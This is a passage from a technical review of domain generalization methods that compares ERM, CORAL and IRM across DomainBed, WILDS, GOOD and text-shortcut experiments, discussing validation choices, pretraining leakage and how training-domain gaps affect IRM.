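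The third step can use validation data from three sources:

- *Training-domain validation* uses the smaller parts of the training domains. This makes sense if the test domain resembles them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on all but one of the training domains and measures accuracy on the one left out. It repeats this for each training domain, picks the settings with the best average, and retrains on all of them.
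- *Test-domain validation* uses the smaller part of the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow one look per combination of settings, at the end of training. They don't consider it a valid way to compare methods.

The table gives percentage accuracy with training-domain validation, with standard errors over the three repeats.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 |
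| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 97.7 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 78.5 ± 0.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 83.5 ± 0.8 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 47.6 ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 |
| Average | 66.6 | 67.5 | 65.4 |

CORAL had the highest average of all 14 methods, but was less than a point ahead of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM for any method. They recommend either ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL.

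CORAL's clearest gain is on Office-Home, where it beats ERM by 2.2 points, about five times the standard error of the difference. But with 13 alternatives to ERM tested on seven datasets, one gap that large could arise by chance.

IRM's average is lower than ERM's mostly because of DomainNet, where IRM scores 7 points lower and its results vary a lot between repeats. On the other six datasets, it scores about a quarter of a point lower on average.

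A tie with ERM is also weak evidence about a penalty, because the hyperparameter search can choose a weight so small that the penalty has little effect. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as the reason most methods can match ERM. Among 20 random settings for IRM, the chance that at least one has a penalty weight λ below 1 is about 97%.

The choice of network mattered more than either penalty. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five non-MNIST datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. CORAL's lead over ERM on the same datasets is 1.3 points.

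#### Two versions of the results

Many papers cite the July 2020 preprint, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared only nine methods and reported somewhat different numbers. The next table gives both versions' averages over all seven datasets.

| Validation data | Version | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 2020 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| Training domains | 2021 | 66.6 | 67.5 | 65.4 |
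| Leave one domain out | 2020 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 62.9 |
| Leave one domain out | 2021 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
| Test domain | 2020 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| Test domain | 2021 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 66.9 |

Between the 2020 and 2021 versions of the study, IRM went from first of the three methods to last with test-domain validation, mainly because its accuracy fell from 36.0% to 28.0% on DomainNet and from 67.2% to 63.0% on Office-Home. With training-domain validation, CORAL's lead on Office-Home grew from 1.1 to 2.2 points, mostly because ERM did worse. Differences of a point or two between methods are therefore no larger than the differences between the two versions. Figures from here on are from the 2021 version unless the text gives the year 2020.

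Both versions state that no method beats ERM's average by more than one point, whatever the validation data. That claim is no longer true in the 2021 version, where CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. Much of that lead comes from TerraIncognita and Colored MNIST, where the standard errors are large.

### How validation changes the result on Colored MNIST

IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST depends almost entirely on which domain the validation data comes from. Each cell below shows percentage accuracy with training-domain validation, then with test-domain validation.

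| How often colour agrees with the label in the held-out domain | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.7 → 71.8 | 71.6 → 71.1 | 72.5 → 72.0 |
| 80% | 72.9 → 72.9 | 73.1 → 73.4 | 73.3 → 72.5 |
| 10% | 10.0 → 28.7 | 9.9 → 31.1 | 10.2 → 58.5 |
| Average | 51.5 → 57.8 | 51.5 → 58.6 | 52.0 → 67.7 |

(In the 2020 preprint, the averages went from 51.8% to 70.2% for IRM and from 51.7% to 57.6% for CORAL.)

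The methods perform differently only when the last of the three domains is held out. When either of the others is the test domain, the training data include the domain with reversed colours. Colour then agrees with the label about half the time across the two training domains, so even ERM has to rely on the digit.

When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the training domains, and the digit only 75%. A model that uses colour therefore scores higher in training-domain validation, so even if IRM produced a model that ignored colour completely, it would not be selected.

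Leave-one-domain-out validation fails in a different way. It holds out one of the three domains for testing and another for validation, which leaves only one for training. CORAL then has no second domain to compare with the first, and IRM can't look for a classifier that works in several domains. If the reversed domain is one of the two not used for testing, a model that learned to predict from colour in one of them is wrong most of the time in the other. A model that guesses scores 50%, so the procedure favours settings under which the model learns almost nothing. This probably explains why ERM's accuracy drops to 50.0% and 50.1% on the two easier test domains.

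Test-domain validation raises IRM's accuracy in the reversed domain by 48 points, from 10.2% to 58.5%, but guessing would already give 50%. Up to 40 of those points could therefore come from a penalty so strong that the model stopped using any feature. MMD, a relative of CORAL, scored 50.6%, which looks like guessing. IRM and V-REx (55.2%) did better, but both fell well short of the 75% that a model could reach using only the digit.

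IRM's average of 67.7% is not comparable to the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported in 2019, although the two are close, because the 2019 figure is for the reversed domain alone. The nearest counterpart to the 2019 figure is the 58.5%, which comes from a different network and hyperparameter search.

#### Is test-domain validation ever fair?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They point out that someone with labelled test data could simply train on them. Test-domain validation can also make a method look better than it is. When they tried 100 settings for ERM on PACS instead of 20, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0% with test-domain validation but hardly changed with training-domain validation (85.5% and 85.2%).

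Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Moment Alignment*, arguing that test-domain validation is more realistic because practitioners would rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data. That is a fair description of careful practice, and a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to choose λ but too few to train a network. But the target domain is then no longer unseen, and the comparison is only fair if ERM is also validated on test-domain data. On Colored MNIST, doing so nearly triples ERM's accuracy in the reversed domain without any penalty term.

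### WILDS

Many of DomainBed's domains are image styles that a user would seldom have to classify without labelled examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label some. The shifts in WILDS arise in practice, and its datasets often have far more domains. For example, its training data for product reviews come from 5,008 reviewers, and those for code completion come from over 5,300 repositories.

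Koh and colleagues trained ERM, CORAL and IRM on nine of the ten datasets. They chose the settings, including λ, using validation data from domains that appear in neither the training nor the test data. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over at least three runs. DomainBed reports standard errors, which are smaller than standard deviations, so the two cannot be compared directly.

| Dataset and what is new at test time | Measure | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
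|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: wildlife cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.8 (0.1) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Camelyon17: hospital supplying tumour slides | Accuracy | 70.3 (6.4) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1: batches of cell images | Accuracy | 29.9 (0.4) | 28.4 (0.3) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA: molecular structures | Average precision | 27.2 (0.3) | 17.9 (0.5) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| FMoW: years of satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 (1.3) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.0 (1.4) |
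| PovertyMap: countries in satellite images | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
| Amazon: reviewers | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 53.8 (0.8) | 52.9 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Py150: code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |
| CivilComments: no new domains, but some groups are rare | Accuracy in the worst group | 56.0 (3.6) | 65.6 (1.3) | 66.3 (2.1) |

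Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms, and gives every species the same weight.

On the first eight datasets, CORAL beats ERM only on the wildlife cameras, and IRM never beats it. CORAL's gain there is 1.8 points, slightly more than the standard deviation of ERM's results. The gain is a little surprising because label shift between cameras should hurt CORAL's performance.

Several of the gaps are too large to be noise. CORAL scored 9 points below ERM on the molecules and 2 below on code, while IRM scored 16 points below ERM on the wildlife cameras, 22 on the cell images and 12 on the molecules. A λ close to zero would have given almost the same result as ERM, so either the values that Koh and colleagues tried were too large, or something else in the set-up lowered the scores, such as the way batches combine domains.

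The results on the tumour slides are much less conclusive. CORAL is 11 points behind ERM there, but the standard deviations are between 6 and 8 points for all three methods. The differences between CORAL and ERM on PovertyMap and FMoW are smaller than one standard deviation, as is the difference between IRM and ERM on PovertyMap.

Both penalties gained about 10 points on CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, but Koh and colleagues attribute these gains to their implementation, which shows the model more examples from the rare group. GroupDRO, which targets the worst group, did better still, at 70.0%. The results therefore provide little evidence about the penalties themselves, and the dataset does not test generalisation to new domains.

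There was plenty of room for improvement on unseen domains, since ERM scored 93.2% on new slides from the training hospitals and 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras. The results also make it harder to blame IRM's failures on a lack of domains alone, because IRM did no better than ERM even with thousands of reviewers as domains. However, the theorems on linear models require more domains than spurious features, and nobody knows how many spurious features a review has.

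The DomainBed and WILDS results also differ on validation. In DomainBed, validating on data from the training domains led to better results than holding out whole domains for validation. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that separate validation domains worked as well as data from the training domains, or better. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. A few hundred cameras are fairly interchangeable, but a model's accuracy on cartoons may be a poor guide to its accuracy on photographs.

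### Graphs

GOOD is a benchmark for graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links. It tests each kind of difference between domains in a *covariate* version, where the inputs change, and a *concept* version, where their relation to the label changes. GOOD's *Leaderboard* gives means over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The scores are AUC for GOOD-HIV, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV, and accuracy for the other two datasets.

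| Dataset and what differs | Version | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-HIV, molecular scaffold | Covariate | 69.6 (2.4) | 70.7 (2.3) | 70.2 (2.8) |
| GOOD-HIV, molecular scaffold | Concept | 72.5 (1.3) | 73.0 (1.1) | 71.8 (1.4) |
| GOOD-HIV, size | Covariate | 59.2 (2.3) | 59.4 (2.9) | 59.9 (1.6) |
| GOOD-HIV, size | Concept | 61.9 (2.3) | 60.3 (2.5) | training failed |
| GOOD-Motif, base graph | Covariate | 63.8 (10.4) | 66.2 (9.0) | 59.9 (11.5) |
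| GOOD-Motif, base graph | Concept | 81.3 (0.7) | 81.5 (0.5) | 80.4 (0.8) |
| GOOD-Motif, size | Covariate | 53.5 (4.1) | 53.7 (2.8) | 53.7 (4.1) |
| GOOD-Motif, size | Concept | 70.8 (0.8) | 70.5 (0.6) | 70.2 (0.6) |
| GOOD-CMNIST, colour | Covariate | 27.8 (3.2) | 29.5 (3.2) | 29.0 (2.1) |
| GOOD-CMNIST, colour | Concept | 42.9 (0.7) | 43.0 (0.6) | 42.7 (0.7) |

Every difference between CORAL and ERM is smaller than one standard deviation. CORAL is ahead in eight of the ten cases, but if the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. IRM is ahead of ERM in four cases and behind in five. On the concept version of GOOD-Motif with different base graphs, IRM scores 0.9 points lower than ERM, a small difference but, over ten runs, probably not due to chance.

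IRM gains nothing on the concept versions, where the relation between input and label changes and IRM's penalty should be most useful. Higher scores are possible, since GSAT, a method designed for graphs, reached 47.6% on the concept version of GOOD-CMNIST, but it fell well below ERM on the concept versions of GOOD-Motif.

### A rerun with a newer network

DomainBed's main results are now more than five years old, and recent comparisons may repeat them. For example, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists DomainBed's 2021 figures for PACS: 85.5% for ERM, 86.2% for CORAL and 83.5% for IRM.

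Chen, Si and colleagues ran new experiments with a small vision transformer (ViT-S) instead of ResNet-50. They compared ERM and CORAL on five DomainBed datasets but did not include IRM. The table gives percentage accuracy with standard errors.

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain validation | CORAL, training-domain validation | ERM, test-domain validation | CORAL, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
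| Colored MNIST | 51.7 ± 0.1 | 51.7 ± 0.1 | 54.5 ± 0.2 | 55.7 ± 0.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.8 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.2 ± 0.2 | 76.4 ± 0.5 | 76.9 ± 0.3 | 75.9 ± 0.2 |
| PACS | 79.5 ± 0.3 | 79.2 ± 0.1 | 80.2 ± 0.5 | 80.2 ± 0.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 34.5 ± 0.4 | 29.5 ± 1.1 | 36.5 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |

CORAL no longer has the small lead it had in 2021. On TerraIncognita, it is 5 points behind ERM with training-domain validation and less accurate at all four camera locations, whereas it was 1.5 points ahead in the 2021 results.

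This is better evidence that CORAL's advantage is fragile than that CORAL does harm. Chen, Si and colleagues tried only five random settings per method instead of 20, to save computation. They consider this fair because the limit applies to every method, but CORAL has one more setting to tune than ERM, so a short search probably puts it at a disadvantage. The absolute results are also poor compared with the 46.1% that ERM with ResNet-50 had already reached on TerraIncognita.

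They also measured the cost of the penalty. On the real-image datasets they timed, a training step with CORAL took between 30% and 83% longer than one with ERM, with almost the same memory use. (The times depend partly on what else the hardware was doing.)

### Does pretraining reveal the test domain?

Almost all of these image results come from networks pretrained on a large number of images. If some of those images resemble the test domain, that domain is not really unseen. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues examined how much this matters by comparing two ways of using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the whole network to the training domains, while *linear probing* keeps the pretrained features and trains only the last layer, so it learns much less from those domains.

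| Test data | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| VLCS, average | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
| TerraIncognita, average | 37.6 | 48.1 |

Linear probing matches or beats fine-tuning when the test pictures look like ImageNet, but does far worse on sketches. On several test domains of real photographs, accuracy also rose as Yu and colleagues froze more layers of the network. They conclude that much of the accuracy in such domains comes from pretraining rather than from what the model learned in the training domains.

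CORAL's best result in DomainBed was on Office-Home, where it beat ERM by 2.2 points. In experiments by Yu and colleagues on the same dataset, leaving the pretrained features unchanged beat fine-tuning by 2.4 points. CORAL may therefore have helped by keeping the features closer to their pretrained state rather than by finding what the training domains share. This explanation is unconfirmed, since the two studies were separate and neither measured how far CORAL moved the features, but DomainBed's accuracy figures do not rule it out.

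Yu and colleagues recommend training from scratch or using *self-supervised* pretraining, which learns from images without labels. With self-supervised pretraining, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning on Office-Home (43.4% against 57.3% for one method, MoCo-v2). They take this as a sign of less leakage. It could also mean that features learned without labels are less suited to a linear classifier on any test domain.

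They also recommend judging each trained model on several test domains at once, because it's harder to tune settings to three domains than to one. In four experiments on DomainNet and a similar dataset, NICO++, using three test domains instead of one cut the advantage of test-domain validation by 35% to 79%. When they re-evaluated ten methods under their new rules, the ranking changed.

#### Models trained on web data

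The problem is greater with CLIP, a family of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), an ordinary linear classifier on features from a large CLIP network (ViT-L/14) averages 98.6% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for ERM with ResNet-50 in DomainBed. A penalty could therefore add at most 1.4 points. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that the standard benchmarks also have too few classes and examples to evaluate models like CLIP properly.

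CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many sketches and cartoons, so high accuracy on PACS need not mean that it can handle an unfamiliar style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this directly. The researchers used a classifier to filter out drawings, paintings and other renditions, then trained CLIP models only on natural photographs. They trained other models on random samples of the same size, in which roughly 8% to 14% of the images were renditions. The models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions at every dataset size.

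Leakage of this kind is a less obvious explanation for results on medical images, which are presumably much rarer on the web. In *Feature contamination* (2024), a linear classifier on CLIP features reached 92.9% on slides from the unseen hospital in Camelyon17. In WILDS, ERM, CORAL and IRM had scored between 59.5% and 70.3% on the same hospital. Changing the pretrained model thus made a far larger difference than adding either penalty, although the CLIP classifier still did worse on the unseen hospital than on the training hospitals, where it reached 98.2%.

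With such models, matching features may even be undesirable. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that making a pretrained network's features fully independent of the domain could erase useful knowledge from pretraining. It instead proposes encouraging CLIP's image and text encoders to represent the domain, and requiring independence only at the final classification layer. This objection applies more to CORAL than to IRM, whose condition allows features that reveal the domain.

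Chen, Si and colleagues tested CORAL on frozen CLIP features from the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets, after processing the features with ISR-Mean. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 84.6% to 84.9% on Waterbirds and from 72.2% to 73.0% on CelebA, less than two standard errors in both cases. A small effect is expected because the features are frozen, so any penalty can act only through the last layer. Neither dataset contains a new domain at test time, so the experiment does not show how CORAL would affect CLIP in one.

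## How do the methods fare when the kind of shift is known?

Benchmarks such as DomainBed and WILDS measure a model's accuracy in a new domain, but not what changed between the domains. If IRM does no better than ERM, its penalty may have failed, or the data may have contained no harmful shortcut for it to remove. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have measured the shift in existing datasets and built new datasets with a shortcut that they reverse at test time.

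### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues turned their two definitions into numbers between 0 and 1. With S for the feature values found in only one of the two domains and T for those found in both,

diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over z in S

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, summed over z in T and over the labels y.

(For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z.) The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either domain.

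If brightness is always 0 in training and always 1 at test time, the diversity shift is ½(1 + 1) = 1. For correlation shift, suppose red and green are equally common, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% at test time. Given either colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8, so the correlation shift is ½(0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8.

For real images, nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues estimate them:

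1. Train a network to tell, from an image and its label, whether the image comes from the training or the test data. The network reduces each image to eight features.
2. Estimate how densely the examples from each side fill the space of those features.
3. Compute diversity shift from regions where one side has practically no examples, and correlation shift from regions where both sides have some.

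On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed as in the example, the estimate was 0.67, below the exact 0.8. It fell to zero as the test colours approached the training colours. When Ye and colleagues instead turned the test digits blue, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93. MMD, the distance related to CORAL, was 1.00 for the blue digits but only 0.01 for the reversed colours. This agrees with the earlier calculation that colour alone has no CORAL penalty.

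The table shows their estimates for selected datasets. NICO has photographs of animals and vehicles against different backgrounds, ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for ImageNet, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
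| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Most of the datasets show almost only one kind of shift, but the estimates are rough. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80. The result for ImageNet-R is also odd, because one would expect renditions to show diversity shift, as the drawings in PACS do.

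The method needs labelled examples from the test domain, so researchers can use it to describe the shift in a benchmark but not to predict which kind of shift an unseen domain will bring.

### CORAL and IRM in the two groups

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods, using a ResNet-18 for every dataset except Colored MNIST. They followed DomainBed's search procedure, and for Colored MNIST and CelebA they used validation data from the test domain to choose the settings. The table gives percentage accuracy with standard errors.

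| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 81.6 ± 0.6 | 81.1 ± 0.3 |
| Office-Home | Diversity | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 63.8 ± 0.3 | 63.0 ± 0.2 |
| TerraIncognita | Diversity | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 38.3 ± 0.7 | 42.0 ± 1.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 94.2 ± 0.3 | 95.0 ± 0.4 |
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 0.5 | 60.2 ± 2.4 |
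| CelebA | Correlation | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 86.3 ± 0.5 | 85.4 ± 1.2 |
| NICO | Correlation | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |

Ye and colleagues ranked the methods by giving each one a point for every dataset on which it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and subtracting a point for every dataset on which it trailed ERM by more than that. CORAL scored 0 under diversity shift and −1 under correlation shift, and IRM scored −1 and 0. None of the 15 methods scored above zero under both kinds of shift.

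The pattern matches the theory's predictions for CORAL and IRM, but the evidence is weak. CORAL gained one point on PACS for beating ERM by 0.1, because ERM's standard error there rounds to zero, and lost only one point on TerraIncognita for trailing it by 4.3.

One would not expect IRM to help much under diversity shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) analyses the case where the relation between the whole input and the label is the same in every domain and only the inputs change. IRM and ERM then reach the same solution with unlimited data and behave similarly with limited data.

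Under correlation shift, IRM's advantage comes from Colored MNIST alone. One reason may be how Ye and colleagues divided the other two datasets. In CelebA, gender agrees with the usual hair colour for 96% of the people in one training domain and 92% in the other. In NICO, the background agrees with the usual class in 98% of the pictures in one training domain and 95% in the other. These gaps of 4 and 3 points are much smaller than the 10-point gap in Colored MNIST, so there is less variation between training domains for the IRM penalty to use.

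### How different the training domains must be

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, measured the effect of this gap on Colored MNIST. They kept the average agreement between colour and label across the two training domains at 80% and increased the difference between the domains, for example to 75% and 85%. The agreement in the test domain was always 10%.

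IRM beat ERM whenever there was a gap, and it did better than guessing once the gap reached 5 points. As the gap widened further, IRM's accuracy approached the 70.6% of a model trained on grayscale images.

A narrow gap makes the task hard because it makes the IRMv1 penalty small. For the best colour-only predictor, the penalty is about 0.96 times the square of the gap, which is 0.0024 for a gap of 5 points, 0.0096 for 10 points and 0.15 for 40 points. With a narrow gap, λ must therefore be very large for the penalty to outweigh the lower training loss that colour offers.

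Choe and colleagues also made the digit a less reliable guide to the label by flipping more labels in one training domain than in the other, while keeping the colours as in the original dataset. IRM reached 66.2% accuracy in the test domain when both training domains had the same share of flipped labels, and 70.4% when the shares differed by 5 percentage points. IRM can therefore still work when the relation between digit and label varies slightly across training domains.

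At a difference of 10 points, the digit varied as much as the colour, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model either dropped both features or weighted them equally. At larger differences, IRM relied increasingly on colour and eventually became about as inaccurate as ERM. IRM therefore relies on whichever relation varies less in training, which may not be the one a person would consider relevant.

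A text version gave an equally clear result. Choe and colleagues took sentences from film reviews and ended most of the positive ones with a full stop and most of the negative ones with an exclamation mark, using the same percentages as in Colored MNIST. With the punctuation reversed at test time, ERM classified 30.4% of the sentences correctly and IRM 61.4%. A model trained without the added punctuation reached 61.5%. However, the model was very simple, as it averaged word vectors and ignored word order.

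### Three ways to generate a shortcut in text

Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether it matters how a shortcut arises. They passed each text through DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and averaged its outputs into 768 features. They kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear layer on top, using either ERM or IRMv1, so the two methods differed only in their objective.

The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article from AG News was about, and whether a plot description from IMDB belonged to a thriller or a romance. All classes were equally common in every domain. For each task, Grunenwald and colleagues created a shortcut in three ways:

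- **Label-generated:** They flipped 20% of the training labels, then inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text. The word agreed with the label in 70% of the texts in one training domain and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** A hidden variable influenced both the recorded label and the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other.
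- **Selection bias:** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing property agreed with the label 70% or 90% of the time. For book reviews this was the star rating, and for the other tasks the length of the text.

At test time, the shortcut's correlation with the label was always reversed. (*Rethinking GA2Ms* attributes correlation shift in general to a hidden variable, which fits the second mechanism best.) The table gives percentage accuracy for ERM and then IRM, averaged over three runs.

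| Shortcut | Task | Same domains as in training | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 81.4 → 75.8 | 11.7 → 67.2 |
| Label-generated | News topics | 81.0 → 76.9 | 41.7 → 79.8 |
| Label-generated | Film genres | 81.2 → 79.0 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9 → 83.3 | 50.1 → 63.8 |
| Confounding | News topics | 86.2 → 74.5 | 24.4 → 69.9 |
| Confounding | Film genres | 74.0 → 71.8 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
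| Selection bias | Book reviews | 84.3 → 78.8 | 54.4 → 72.1 |
| Selection bias | News topics | 92.6 → 88.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 |
| Selection bias | Film genres | 79.4 → 71.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

When the shortcut was reversed, IRM won all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. In the training domains it lost all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because the shortcut was still useful there.

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap between the training domains, and their results agree with those of Choe and colleagues. With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and a wider gap generally helped more.

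The size of IRM's advantage depends heavily on how many labels are flipped. Flipping labels makes the meaning of the text a less reliable guide to the label, while the inserted word stays as reliable as before. For news topics with the label-generated shortcut, raising the share of flipped labels from zero to 25% cut ERM's accuracy from 80.7% to 30.9%, while IRM's rose from 73.3% to 80.5%. IRM was therefore worse than ERM on this task when no labels were flipped, but on the other two tasks it kept a clear lead even then.

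Two further details make the nine wins weaker evidence for IRM. Grunenwald and colleagues set λ to 100 because it did well on data with the shortcut reversed, which amounts to test-domain validation. The results of that search also contradict the main results for confounding, because ERM beat IRM on all three tasks, at every λ and every share of flipped labels. On film genres with 20% flipped labels, for instance, ERM scored 79.6% and IRM between 73.7% and 77.2%. The evidence for IRM is therefore much stronger for the other two kinds of shortcut.

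#### Gender in biographies

The next experiment used a shortcut already present in the data. Bias in Bios contains about 400,000 short biographies, each with a profession and a gender. Grunenwald and colleagues trained models to distinguish between pairs of professions, one in which most biographies describe men and one in which most describe women. The text often reveals gender through names and pronouns.

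They sampled the biographies so that the subject's gender was the usual one for the profession 99% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. They also flipped 25% of the training labels and raised λ to 1,000.

Averaged over ten pairs, accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for pairs with similar biographies. For the five such pairs, which include physician and nurse, average accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3%. For the five pairs with very different biographies, such as rapper and nurse, it rose from 58.4% to 85.3%. The gains differ mainly because ERM relies less on gender when the rest of the text makes the profession obvious.

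#### Actor names in film reviews

Actors' names are a harder test because a pretrained model may already associate them with good or bad films. In 5% of the reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. In one training domain, Freeman appeared only in positive reviews and Sandler only in negative ones. In the other, this held 85% of the time.

Some columns of the next table show percentage accuracy over a mixture of unchanged reviews, reviews with a helpful name and reviews with a misleading name. The others show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when a misleading name appeared in an otherwise unchanged review.

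| Method | Accuracy | Average loss | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 18.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 14.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 8.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 4.9 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A larger λ reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name, but eventually lowered accuracy itself. At λ = 100, the average drop was small partly because opposite effects offset each other. A misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but *raised* it by 5.1 points on positive ones. The model had started to associate Sandler's name with good reviews. The trade-off was milder when a quarter of the reviews contained one of the names. In that case, λ = 50 raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and cut the average drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

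#### What the text experiments leave open

Grunenwald and colleagues did not fine-tune the whole network, although users of language models commonly do. They warn that IRM may behave differently in a large trainable network, which has more ways to satisfy the penalty without ignoring the shortcut.

They did not test CORAL either. In the two-class tasks with inserted words, each word is equally common in both training domains, as the colours are in Colored MNIST, so CORAL's penalty would do little to stop a model from using the words as a shortcut.

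Similar methods have shown similar results. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares adaptation methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes this to methods such as MMD and adversarial training often aligning the background, gender or colour instead of the features that matter.

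### Fine-tuned models and natural shortcuts

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) report results much less favourable to IRM in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*. They fine-tuned all of BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, on natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

The experiments moved from artificial to natural data in three steps. The first was a toy task with strings of letters and a small network. The second used real sentence pairs with an added marker, which agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other.

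The third step used two shortcuts that occur naturally in such datasets. One is the wording of the second sentence, since a negation often goes with a contradiction. The other is overlap, since sentences that share many words are often labelled as following from each other. To build domains, Dranker and colleagues trained a second model that could use only the shortcut. They then mixed the examples it got right and wrong, so that the shortcut was right for 70% of the affected examples in one domain and 90% in the other. (Grunenwald and colleagues describe these experiments as using text genres as domains, but the domains here differ in the strength of the shortcut.)

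The table shows scores, with standard deviations, on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The scores are accuracies except in the last row, which uses macro F1.

| Shortcut | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Added letter, toy task | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Added marker, real sentences | 79.2 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.7 |
| Wording of the second sentence | 62.6 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| Word overlap | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

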